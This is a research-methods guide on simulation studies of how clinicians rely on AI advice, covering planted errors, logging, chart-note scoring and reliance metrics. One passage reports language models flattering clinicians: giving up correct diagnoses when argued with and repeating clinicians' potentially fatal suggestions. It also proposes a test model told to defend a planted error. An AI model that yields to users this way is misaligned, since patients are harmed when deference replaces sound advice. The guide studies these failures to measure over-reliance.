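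The physicians were under no time pressure, with about seven minutes per patient and no other patients needing attention. The researchers also asked after every recommendation whether the physician would stop it. This may have put physicians on guard, since doctors on a real ward aren't repeatedly asked that question. Researchers could ask it only at the end, or let the infusion start and see who intervenes.

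Physicians also made only one decision per patient. In intensive care, a doctor who accepts too much noradrenaline will see the blood pressure climb and can reduce the dose. A single decision cannot show whether physicians would correct a mistake like this, or whether they would keep accepting small increases until the total became dangerous. The researchers avoided a sequence of decisions because every choice would have led to a different patient state, leaving few comparable situations to analyse. One compromise is to script a single follow-up, such as a blood pressure reading 20 minutes later, that depends only on whether the physician accepted the unsafe dose.

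Some of the task was unrealistic despite the mannequin and other equipment. Intensive care doctors usually set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose, but here they had to choose a dose for each hour because AI tools of this kind recommend hourly doses. They also could not change the antibiotics or sedation.

### Fixed advice and a model that answers back

The sepsis physicians could read the AI's advice but not question it. Fixed text suits a tool that displays a dose or a risk score, and it ensures that everyone sees the same error. It is less suitable for a language model that clinicians can talk to. Suppose the AI reports that heart failure is unlikely in the invented woman, and the clinician types, "What about her swollen ankles?" A live model might correct the error at once or give a persuasive reason to ignore the ankles. Researchers can use fixed text to test whether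 clinicians notice the problem, but they need a live model to test whether noticing it leads to better advice.

A clinician's own views can change the AI's advice, a difficulty already visible in the GPT-4 trial. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version answered each case 20 times with the case alone, 20 times with an expert's diagnoses and next steps added, and 20 times with a flawed set added. The flawed set left out the right diagnosis and proposed steps that could delay that diagnosis or harm the patient. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic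 the clinician.

The input influenced the models' answers. The share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after the models saw the expert's list. The right diagnosis appeared 20.4 percentage points more often after expert input and 5.4 points less often after flawed input. The gain partly reflects copying, since the expert's list contained the right diagnosis.

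The effect of flawed input varied greatly between models. GPT-4o's score fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's score on its high reasoning setting did not fall. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini on that setting.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When the clinician made a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up its correct diagnosis 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted a correct argument only 26% to 28% of the time. A clinician who challenges an AI's mistake could therefore find that it agrees immediately or keeps its answer, depending on the model. These rates may not hold for the newer models of late 2026.

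The study did not measure how the altered advice affected clinicians' decisions, but its findings pose a problem for any live test. A clinician who tells the model a wrong initial view may receive worse advice than one who tells it a correct view. If the first clinician then does badly, the cause may be over-reliance on the AI, or the clinician's initial error may have made the advice worse. Researchers can separate the two by also running the model on the case alone and comparing that answer with the advice the clinician received.

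Clinicians may also converse little with a live model, even when they are free to. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 physicians who answered before the AI never wrote anything to it beyond the required case and answers. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked on cases with chat models. Most used short prompts to look something up or confirm a view, and took one reassuring detail from the answer before moving on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Layout and framing affect how much clinicians converse with the model, so a live test should match the real tool in both.

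A mixed design keeps some control by showing every clinician the same prepared first message, with or without a planted error, and having a live model answer any questions after that. Researchers have to decide whether the model may retract the error, and they should report their choice. Letting the model respond freely is closer to real use, while instructing it to defend the error tests a worse case.

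### Keeping a live test repeatable

Everett and colleagues observed that a live model can give two clinicians different advice on the same case even when they type the same words. Some of this variation is unavoidable. The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are, but Lopez and colleagues could not change it on the commercial reasoning models. They instead ran each case 20 times, which shows how often a given mistake appears.

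Such a trial run should come before any clinician takes part. If the model makes a mistake in one run out of ten, on average two of 20 clinicians will see it, and there is a 12% chance that none will (0.9²⁰). Researchers who need every clinician to face that mistake will have to show a saved answer that contains it.

The following steps remove most of the avoidable variation:

- Record the exact model version, settings and standing instructions, and keep them unchanged until the last participant has finished. Cusacovich and colleagues allowed no updates or bug fixes to their tool once the study had begun.
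- Have the software paste in the case and open a new conversation for each patient. In the GPT-4 trial, six of 70 physicians left out their own answers, carried on in an old conversation or otherwise departed from the instructions.
- Check that each display is complete. The comparison of the physician's and the AI's views, a central feature of that trial, was missing in 10% of cases where the AI answered second.
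- Save every answer as the clinician saw it, and have experts who do not know what the clinician decided judge whether it was right.

A live AI also makes its own errors, and clinicians might have made the same ones without it. To account for this, Cusacovich and colleagues ran their GPT-4o assistant in every consultation but hid it in those assigned to have no AI. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's error in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where the visible AI was wrong, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) where the hidden AI was wrong. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the study suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

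The figure with the hidden AI may be high partly because the assistant had access only to the conversation, so if the doctor never asked about a symptom, both lacked that information. Doctors with the visible AI did better overall, naming the right diagnosis among their three in 75% of consultations compared with 65% without it, though they had no access to their usual reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

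Simulated patients need the same scrutiny as the AI. An audit of the transcripts found that the AI patient had departed from its role in 16 of the 260 consultations, and excluding these barely changed the result. Actors are harder to audit, but they can show physical signs such as breathlessness.

### Briefing, concealment and debriefing

Participants' trust in the AI is affected by what they hear about it beforehand. Festor and colleagues told physicians that the system had done well on past records in several settings but had not yet been tested prospectively. Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the output could contain errors or gaps and encouraged them to challenge it. The best briefing for a hospital's test is probably the one its staff will receive when the tool arrives, including the same training and accuracy figures. The test would overestimate over-reliance if its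 briefing were more enthusiastic than the real one, and underestimate it if the briefing were more sceptical.

Participants can know that the AI makes mistakes without spoiling the test. They should not know that researchers have planted errors, how many there are or which cases contain them, because they would then search for the errors in a way they never would at work.

Withholding this information is milder than stating something false, as the Imperial briefing did when it described a validated system that had produced none of the advice. Researchers can often avoid false statements by saying that participants will see "recommendations in the form the tool would give them". The consent form can add that the team will explain some details only at the end. This may make a few participants suspicious, but it lets them agree to having some information withheld.

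An ethics committee should review the concealment before anyone takes part. The Imperial team had approval from its university and the UK's Health Research Authority. The Madrid consultations took place in April and May 2025, but the committee did not confirm that they needed no approval until August 2026. The Madrid researchers planted no errors, so they had much less to justify.

Researchers should begin the debriefing by asking participants whether they suspected any errors in the advice, because participants can't answer reliably once they know that errors were planted. The researchers should then explain which advice was wrong, why, and what the right treatment was. Otherwise, a junior doctor who accepted a dangerous dose in the simulation could prescribe it to a patient the same day. Festor and colleagues told all the physicians in their study that the recommendations were invented,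 so that the unsafe ones would not affect the physicians' view of real AI tools.

Participants who are debriefed promptly may warn colleagues who have not yet taken part, but delaying the correction of a dangerous error would protect the data while putting patients at risk. The Madrid study limited contact between participants by accepting no more than one doctor per clinic, which a hospital testing its own staff cannot do. The hospital can instead run the sessions close together, ask participants not to discuss the cases, and prepare a second set of cases with the errors in different places.

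The debriefing can also improve the tool. Kang and colleagues set aside about 10 of their 45 minutes for debriefing. The nurses discussed where the warning should appear, how to train staff to use the tool and how too many false alarms would destroy their trust in it. Before the tool went live, the team made most of the software changes the nurses suggested, including an indicator that appears when a patient's colour changes.

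## What to record about accepted, rejected and documented decisions

Many clinical systems record little more than whether the clinician clicked "accept" or "override", and these clicks can be a poor guide to what the clinician did. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment to US primary care doctors for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 60% of the time and postponed it 15% of the time. Accepted orders went into a basket to await the doctor's signature, and doctors signed only about a third of them.

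In the trial of the same alert, doctors who saw it placed orders that matched its recommendations for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors for whom it ran silently in the background. The clicks alone made the alert look close to a failure. Some doctors presumably dismissed it and then ordered the treatment themselves.

Among patients whose doctors never saw the alert, 34.6% still received what it recommended, so decisions often match an alert by coincidence. Researchers who counted every match as acceptance would have credited the alert with decisions it did not influence.

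A single click to accept or reject the advice does not show whether clinicians accepted only part of it, or rejected all of it but still moved their own decision closer to it.

### The record of one trial

The record below is for an invented clinician treating the invented 74-year-old woman, who has both pneumonia and heart failure. The AI's message was misleading: "Pneumonia likely, heart failure unlikely. Give antibiotics and one litre of intravenous fluid."

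| Field | Invented entry | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and advice version | Breathlessness case, misleading message, fourth of nine cases | Links the decision to the exact words on the screen |
| Initial answer | Pneumonia and heart failure; oxygen, antibiotics, intravenous diuretic | Shows which parts of the advice conflicted with it |
| Initial confidence | 6 out of 10 | Separates firm views from guesses |
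| Advice opened | Yes, after 3 min 5 s; on screen for 40 s | Clinicians can't follow advice they never opened |
| Final answer | Pneumonia; oxygen, antibiotics, 250 ml of intravenous fluid, no diuretic | The decision that researchers score |
| Final confidence | 8 out of 10 | Shows whether the advice reassured the clinician |
| Stated agreement | Clicked "Reject"; rated agreement 2 out of 5 | Shows how the clinician saw the decision |
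| Partial acceptance | Antibiotics already planned; a quarter of the fluid accepted; diuretic dropped | Separates coincidence from influence |
| Escalation | Did not ask for help before or after the advice | A senior colleague might have caught the error |
| Time | 1 min 20 s from opening the advice to the final answer | Shows how long the clinician had to reconsider |
| Sources checked | Before the advice: examination, X-ray, blood results. After it: none | Shows whether the clinician tested the advice against the chart |
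| Reason given | "Known heart failure, a litre is too much" | Can be compared with the other entries |
| Chart note | "Fever, cough, raised CRP. Treat as pneumonia. AI tool suggested IV fluids, not followed because of known heart failure. Oxygen, antibiotics, 250 ml fluid. Review in one hour." | Shows what the next clinician would learn |

Before seeing the AI's advice, the clinician planned to give a diuretic and no fluid. Afterwards, they gave some fluid and no diuretic. The expert panel requires the diuretic, so this is a harmful switch, even though the button recorded a rejection and the clinician seems to believe they rejected the advice. They also became more confident.

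Clinicians should enter their final answer before they rate their agreement with the AI's advice or give a reason, because someone who has just said they disagree may change their answer to match. If the real tool has an "accept" button, the simulation should keep it in the same place.

Researchers should also record the direction of each change. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a platform for testing mental health software. The platform logs whether the user accepts the AI's severity rating, raises it, lowers it or defers the decision. Direction also matters when a doctor rejects a recommended drug dose, because giving more carries different risks from giving less.

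The entries for time and sources are process measures: they describe how a clinician reached a decision. They are useful but ambiguous. A clinician who answers five seconds after the advice appears may have accepted it blindly or may have already reached the same conclusion, and researchers can tell which only from the initial answer. Forty seconds with the advice on screen may include 30 seconds of talking to the nurse. Eye tracking can reduce this ambiguity, but it needs special equipment. At a minimum, the software should save the time of every click so that researchers can check their interpretation against the full sequence.

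### What clinicians give as reasons

For years, hospitals have collected reasons for overriding alerts, but many are uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 38% of them, the physician chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu, and in another 43% "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. Physicians typed a comment in 0.3% of cases, and about two thirds of those comments were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC".

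However, an empty reason does not mean the decision was bad. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The hospitals' alerts appeared almost as often as doctors ordered drugs, and most warned about duplicate prescriptions, so physicians had little cause to explain each override.

More specific reasons can also mislead, because providers don't always do what they said they would. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked what US primary care providers did after they overrode warnings about drug interactions. Providers had chosen "will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, but the charts showed monitoring after only 43 of them (36%). Of 35 promises to adjust the dose, 21 led to an adjustment or suitable monitoring. The sample came from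 the 62 providers who overrode the most alerts, so typical providers may keep more of these promises.

Slight and colleagues also looked at 80 overrides with the menu reason "other" and no explanation. For 70 of them, the patient's notes contained a plausible reason, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before.

Many of the reasons doctors give for overriding advice only postpone the decision. In the kidney disease study, doctors promised in 88% of overrides to repeat the blood pressure reading, review the chart or discuss the treatment with the patient. These are sensible steps before prescribing, but they don't show whether the doctor agreed with the advice.

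Simulation lets researchers check a clinician's stated reason almost immediately. If a clinician rejects the AI's advice because they "will check the blood results first", the log shows whether they opened the results. The menu of reasons should offer choices that researchers can check, such as "the advice conflicts with a finding" followed by a list of findings. It should also include "I had already decided", so that clinicians who independently reached the same decision as the AI don't have to invent a reason for agreeing.

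### When asking for a reason changes the decision

The usual objection to requiring clinicians to give reasons is that it changes the behaviour under study, and there is evidence that it does. Cenacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians wrote fewer inappropriate prescriptions when they had to justify exceptions. The requirement was meant to do this, but the same effect could distort a test of an AI. If clinicians can accept advice with one click but have to type a sentence to reject it, some will accept advice they doubt, and researchers will mistake reluctance to type for trust in the AI.

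The size of this effect for AI advice is unknown. In Cenacchi and colleagues' simulation, an extra confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%, but the "psychologists" were software programmed to change some overrides to acceptances when overriding took more effort, so acceptance was bound to rise.

Compulsory responses are also a burden, and clinicians find ways around them. The kidney disease alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart and stayed until the doctor responded. One doctor wrote in the comment box, in capital letters, to ask that an alert be removed because it stopped them from starting a visit. Doctors could choose "Remind me next visit" without giving a reason, and some did so at visit after visit. Samal and colleagues also found four drug orders that doctors seem to have signed by mistake, one of which was discovered when a patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on their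 list. The researchers note that earlier research has linked such errors to alerts that block the user's work.

If a hospital has already decided whether its tool will require clinicians to give reasons, it should test the tool that way. Otherwise, it can randomly assign half of the clinicians to give a reason each time they accept or reject the advice, and the other half to give none. If the first group makes fewer harmful switches and about as many helpful ones, the requirement is probably worth the extra time. If it also makes fewer helpful switches, the requirement may only be making clinicians stick to their first answer.

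### How others judge a clinician who rejects the AI

Clinicians at work also have to consider how a court would see their decision. In the interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation. Two others expected AI to give them a clearer justification to record.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge doctors who use AI advice. In March 2020, US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made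 the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
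|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The 6.07 corrects what must be a misprint, since the paper gives 60.07 on a seven-point scale.

Both papers emphasise that doctors look least reasonable when they reject advice to give standard care. But those doctors also gave a nonstandard dose, which could have counted against them even without any AI. The first two rows are a cleaner comparison, because in both the doctor gave the standard dose and the patient came to harm. Among US adults, a doctor who overruled the AI to give that dose scored 1.22 points lower in 2020 and 0.42 points lower in 2023. Among German doctors, the difference was 0.24 points and not statistically significant.

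The penalty for rejecting AI advice therefore seems real among US laypeople, but it was much smaller in the later study. Perhaps people had become more used to AI making mistakes. But the two studies recruited through different companies and excluded many participants (nearly half of the Americans in the later one), so the difference may not reflect a shift in public opinion.

Radiology experiments suggest that how a doctor uses the AI also affects perceived liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had missed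 the problem too, and when the jurors knew the AI's error rates.

Penn State's article reports a follow-up study, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked once before seeing it and again afterward. Recording an initial answer, which researchers need for other reasons, may therefore also protect clinicians, but it requires two readings of every scan.

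These participants all judged a short written story alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. A simulation can provide more expert judgments. In Lawton, Porter and Habli's *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025), clinicians in the UK's National Health Service held consultations with actors while using simulated AI tools, and other clinicians then read the transcripts and judged the decisions. English courts apply a similar test in negligence cases when they ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did.

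Participants in a simulation know that nobody will sue them, so they may reject advice more freely and write more candid notes than they would at work.

### Scoring the chart note

A clinician can make a good decision but write a chart note that misleads the next person to treat the patient, so the note is worth scoring as a separate outcome.

Guidance on what the note should contain is recent and inconsistent. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) makes clinicians accountable for any AI output that informs a decision or a record. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide from Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, advises doctors to record the system's name and version, how and when they used it, and their clinical rationale. PICA, a US malpractice insurer, recommends recording whether the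 clinician accepted, modified or rejected the advice, which allows for partial acceptance.

The Medical Council of New Zealand's consultation draft, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care*, would have required doctors to record every use of AI, whether they accepted or rejected each recommendation, and why. Under the final version, *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), doctors should record AI use where it influences a decision. They need to give reasons only if the use was unusual or if rejecting the advice has significant implications for the patient.

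The final rule is easier to follow, and it avoids filling charts with stock phrases like those in the Saudi hospitals. But it relies on doctors to notice when an AI has influenced them, and many physicians in the mental health study by Ryan and colleagues seem not to have noticed. Such doctors could leave the AI out of their notes in good faith.

The short scheme below scores the note from the invented record. It applies only to clinicians who opened the advice.

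| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Invented note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the clinician record consulting an AI? | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with the tool's name and the version or time | 1: "AI tool" |
| Did they record what it advised? | No | In part | Everything that bears on the decision | 1: mentions the fluid, omits "heart failure unlikely" |
| Did they explain why they followed or overrode it? | No, or a stock phrase such as "clinical judgement" | A general reason | A reason based on this patient | 2: known heart failure |
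| Does the note match the recorded behaviour? | It contradicts the log | It omits a change made after the advice | It matches | 0: "not followed", but the clinician gave some of the fluid and dropped the diuretic |

The note gets 4 out of 6 for completeness and 0 out of 2 for accuracy. Researchers should report the two scores separately, because in a combined total a detailed but false note could earn 6 out of 8. A hospital should also check notes against its own rules, because completeness is different from compliance. Under the New Zealand guidance, for example, a doctor who follows routine advice does not have to explain why.

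The instructions should ask participants to write the note they would normally leave for a colleague taking over the patient. The instructions should not mention the AI, because a reminder to document it would mostly test whether participants can follow instructions. If the hospital's real template has a box for AI use, the mock chart should have one too.

Two clinicians should score each note independently. They first read the note and the AI's message and answer the three completeness questions without seeing the reference answer, because knowing it might make them harsher on clinicians who got the case wrong. They then receive the log and judge whether the note matches it.

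Researchers usually report the raters' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 40 notes mentions the AI and agree on 34 (85%). If each finds a mention in half of the notes, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. If each finds a mention in 90% of the notes, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Researchers should therefore report the raw agreement too.

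Raters in studies of overrides have agreed well on this kind of judgment. In the Saudi pilot, kappa was 0.71 for whether an override was appropriate. In the US study, a pharmacist reviewed all 338 charts and a physician independently checked 80 of them, with a kappa of 0.84. A hospital with many notes could also have one rater review them all and a second review only a sample, once its raters agree well on a practice set.

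### Think-aloud, interviews and workload ratings

Logs record what clinicians did but rarely why. In a think-aloud session, the method Rahdari and colleagues used, clinicians describe their thoughts while they work. This can reveal why a clinician moved on quickly from the AI's answer, when a log would record only a short page visit. But speaking takes time, and explaining a decision aloud may lead clinicians to check it more carefully than usual. Clinicians also tend to fall silent at the hardest moments, and they can't describe their doubts while talking to a patient. Researchers should therefore use think-aloud with a few extra participants and exclude those participants' decisions from the main results.

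Interviewing clinicians after the simulation avoids influencing their decisions. Lawton and colleagues interviewed clinicians immediately after their simulated consultations. One said that disagreeing with the AI had shaken their confidence in the next consultation too, which suggests that bad advice in one case can affect the next. Another said they would have taken extra time to look at the guidelines in real life, so the simulation may have discouraged checking that would happen at work.

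In interviews, people reconstruct their reasons, often in a more favourable light. Asking "Did the AI influence you?" invites the kind of answer that was very unreliable in the study by Ryan and colleagues. It is better to replay the log and ask about a specific moment, for example, "You removed the diuretic here. What were you thinking?" The interview should take place before participants learn in the debriefing which advice was wrong.

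Workload scales measure how demanding a task felt. The best known, NASA's Task Load Index, has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A low score may mean that the AI saved the clinician work or that the clinician stopped checking its advice, and the record of sources checked helps to show which. If effort falls but clinicians still open the blood results, the tool has probably made the work easier. If they no longer open them, the lower effort may be a sign of over-reliance.

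Timing affects these ratings too. A single rating at the end combines cases with sound and misleading advice, and the last or most stressful patient may influence it most. A full questionnaire after every patient adds to the workload it is meant to measure. Asking one question about mental effort after each case and giving the full scale at the end is a reasonable compromise.

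## Turning the records into measures

The invented clinician in the last record clicked "Reject", gave a quarter of the recommended fluid and dropped the diuretic. To combine hundreds of records like this, researchers have to reduce each one to a few codes. The same clinicians can look careful or careless depending on which codes and denominators researchers choose.

### The eight combinations

The simplest scheme marks the initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer as right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight combinations. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, call these reliance patterns.

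The table gives their counts for an invented test and a real one. In the invented test, 50 clinicians each receive advice on 12 cases, and the advice is wrong on four. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes the real test, in which 223 dermatologists judged 24 skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. The advice was wrong on five of the lesions.

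| Code | Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | Invented test | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Error remains | 76 | 543 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Clinician corrects the error alone | 4 | 3 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 96 | 1,245 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch | 64 | 139 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch | 30 | 82 |
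| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | 90 | 487 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Clinician abandons a confirmed answer | 4 | 6 |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Correct agreement | 236 | 2,847 |
| Total | | | | | 600 | 5,352 |

Papers name these combinations differently, so comparing the codes is safer than comparing the names. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) even calls a helpful switch "beneficial over-reliance".

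The scheme also depends on where researchers draw the line between right and wrong. The dermatologists used a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and an answer about a malignant lesion counted as right only above 60. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after the AI correctly advised 80 had moved halfway to the AI's answer but was still counted as wrong. This probably explains part of why there were very few helpful switches.

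When there are more than two possible answers, researchers also need to code whether the final answer matches the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* points out that people who don't follow misleading advice may be right or may have made a different mistake.

### Switching rates and their denominators

The rate of harmful switching is the number of harmful switches divided by the number of trials, but researchers disagree about which trials to count. The next table shows three choices. For helpful switches, the second and third rows use right advice and wrong initial answers instead.

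| Trials counted | Harmful switches, invented | Harmful switches, dermatologists | Helpful switches, invented | Helpful switches, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 30 of 600 (5%) | 82 of 5,352 (1.5%) | 64 of 600 (11%) | 139 of 5,352 (2.6%) |
| Trials with wrong advice (for helpful switches, right advice) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 82 of 1,115 (7.4%) | 64 of 400 (16%) | 139 of 4,237 (3.3%) |
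| Wrong advice and a right initial answer (for helpful switches, right advice and a wrong initial answer) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 82 of 569 (14.4%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 139 of 1,384 (10.0%) |

The same 30 harmful switches give a rate of 5%, 15% or 25%, depending on which trials are in the denominator. The 7% reported for pathologists under time pressure is a share of all trials, so it can be compared with the dermatologists' 1.5% but not with their 14.4%.

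A rate based on all trials also changes with the number of errors the researchers plant. If the invented test had wrong advice on two cases per clinician instead of four, and clinicians behaved the same way, the rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The 25% rate would stay the same because it includes only trials in which a harmful switch was possible. This makes it the best measure of how clinicians respond to wrong advice, though it is based on only 120 of the 600 trials.

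### Two rates or a single score

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use the narrowest denominator:

- Relative AI reliance = helpful switches / (helpful switches + under-reliance), or 011 / (011 + 010)
- Relative self-reliance = correct overrides / (correct overrides + harmful switches), or 101 / (101 + 100)

In the invented test, relative AI reliance is 64/160, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 90/120, or 75%. The dermatologists scored 10.0% and 85.6%, respectively. Both measures exclude trials in which the AI agreed with the clinician's initial answer, because a clinician who keeps that answer may or may not have relied on the AI.

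Neither measure means much alone, because a clinician who ignores all advice scores 100% for self-reliance. Reporting both also shows which one a change to the tool has affected. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to an AI that detected fake hotel reviews, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% and 69%). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations improved its overall score by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

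Campagner and colleagues prefer a single score. They add up helpful switches, correct overrides and errors the clinician corrected alone. They also count trials in which the AI confirmed a right answer and the clinician became more confident, or confirmed a wrong answer and the clinician became less confident. They then divide the total by the number of trials.

An advantage of this score is that it uses trials in which the AI agreed with the clinician. But a clinician who is right and already completely confident can't become more confident, so agreeing with correct advice lowers their score. The score also seems sensitive to details of the calculation. Campagner and colleagues give 0.52 for a study in which 21 professionals read heart tracings, while Cabitza and colleagues, in *Calibrating Reliance*, give 0.17 for what appears to be the same study. Their scale rates 0.52 as "very good"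 and 0.17 as "insufficient". Readers can check such scores if researchers publish all eight counts.

### Weight of advice

For a dose or a probability, researchers can measure how far the clinician moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The clinician in the invented record planned to give no intravenous fluid, read advice to give 1,000 ml, and then gave 250 ml. The weight of advice is (250 − 0) / (1,000 − 0), or 0.25. The table shows this result and four cases in which the formula works less well.

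| Initial dose (ml) | Advice (ml) | Final dose (ml) | What the clinician did | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 250 | Moved a quarter of the way | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Went past the advice | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 100 | Moved away from the advice | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 950 | 1,000 | 800 | Moved away after a small disagreement | −3.00 | 0.43 |
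| 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | Left a dose the AI had confirmed | Undefined (division by zero) | 0.50 |

The fourth clinician changed the dose by only 150 ml, but the score of −3 would cancel out 12 trials that each scored 0.25. Researchers often clip such values. Küper and colleagues set scores below −1 to −1 and scores above 1 to 1. Others clip scores to between 0 and 1, so a clinician who moved away from the advice gets a 0, the same score as one who ignored it.

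The normalised version, which Rosbach and colleagues used in their pathology study, always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars make the formula ignore whether a difference is positive or negative, so it can't distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. It also gives 0.5 to anyone who changes a dose the AI had confirmed, and it is still undefined when all three numbers are the same.

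This weakness affects the pathologists' average of 0.51, because the normalised version counts ordinary variation between their two readings as reliance. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted the final estimate, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. But the AI's estimate would get some weight even if nobody had seen it, because the AI's estimates and the experts' second readings both follow the true percentage of tumour cells. Adding a group that read the images twice without AI would show how much of the 0.44 reflects the AI's influence on the experts.

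A safer approach is to use the original formula, exclude trials in which the initial answer and the advice differ by less than a clinically meaningful amount, and report the median and the number of exclusions. Researchers should also analyze right and wrong advice separately. The dermatologists gave significantly more weight to right advice, but the difference was too small to matter much, since both average weights round to 0.1.

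### Incomplete advice, partial acceptance and escalation

Incomplete advice does not fit the eight combinations. Suppose a clinician plans to give the invented woman antibiotics and a diuretic, then reads the AI's advice, "Pneumonia likely. Give antibiotics", and drops the diuretic. If researchers code the advice as right because everything in it is true, the result is 110, which looks as if the clinician abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed. If they code it as wrong, the result is a harmful switch, but they can no longer tell an omission from a false statement.

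The solution is to score each part of the plan and code the advice on the missing part as "silent". The table shows invented results for the diuretic among 100 clinicians who read the incomplete message.

| | Final plan includes the diuretic | Final plan omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial plan included it | 54 | 16 |
| Initial plan omitted it | 6 | 24 |

Of the 70 clinicians who had planned the diuretic, 16 (23%) dropped it. If 5% of clinicians drop it when asked to reconsider without advice, the message accounts for about 18 of the 23 percentage points.

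Scoring each part also handles cases where a clinician accepts only part of the advice. In the invented record, the fluid has a weight of advice of 0.25, and the diuretic is a harmful switch. Researchers can add a strict score for the whole plan, in which the plan is right only if it contains everything the expert panel requires and nothing it prohibits. An average across the parts should not replace this score, because two correct minor items could hide a dangerous one.

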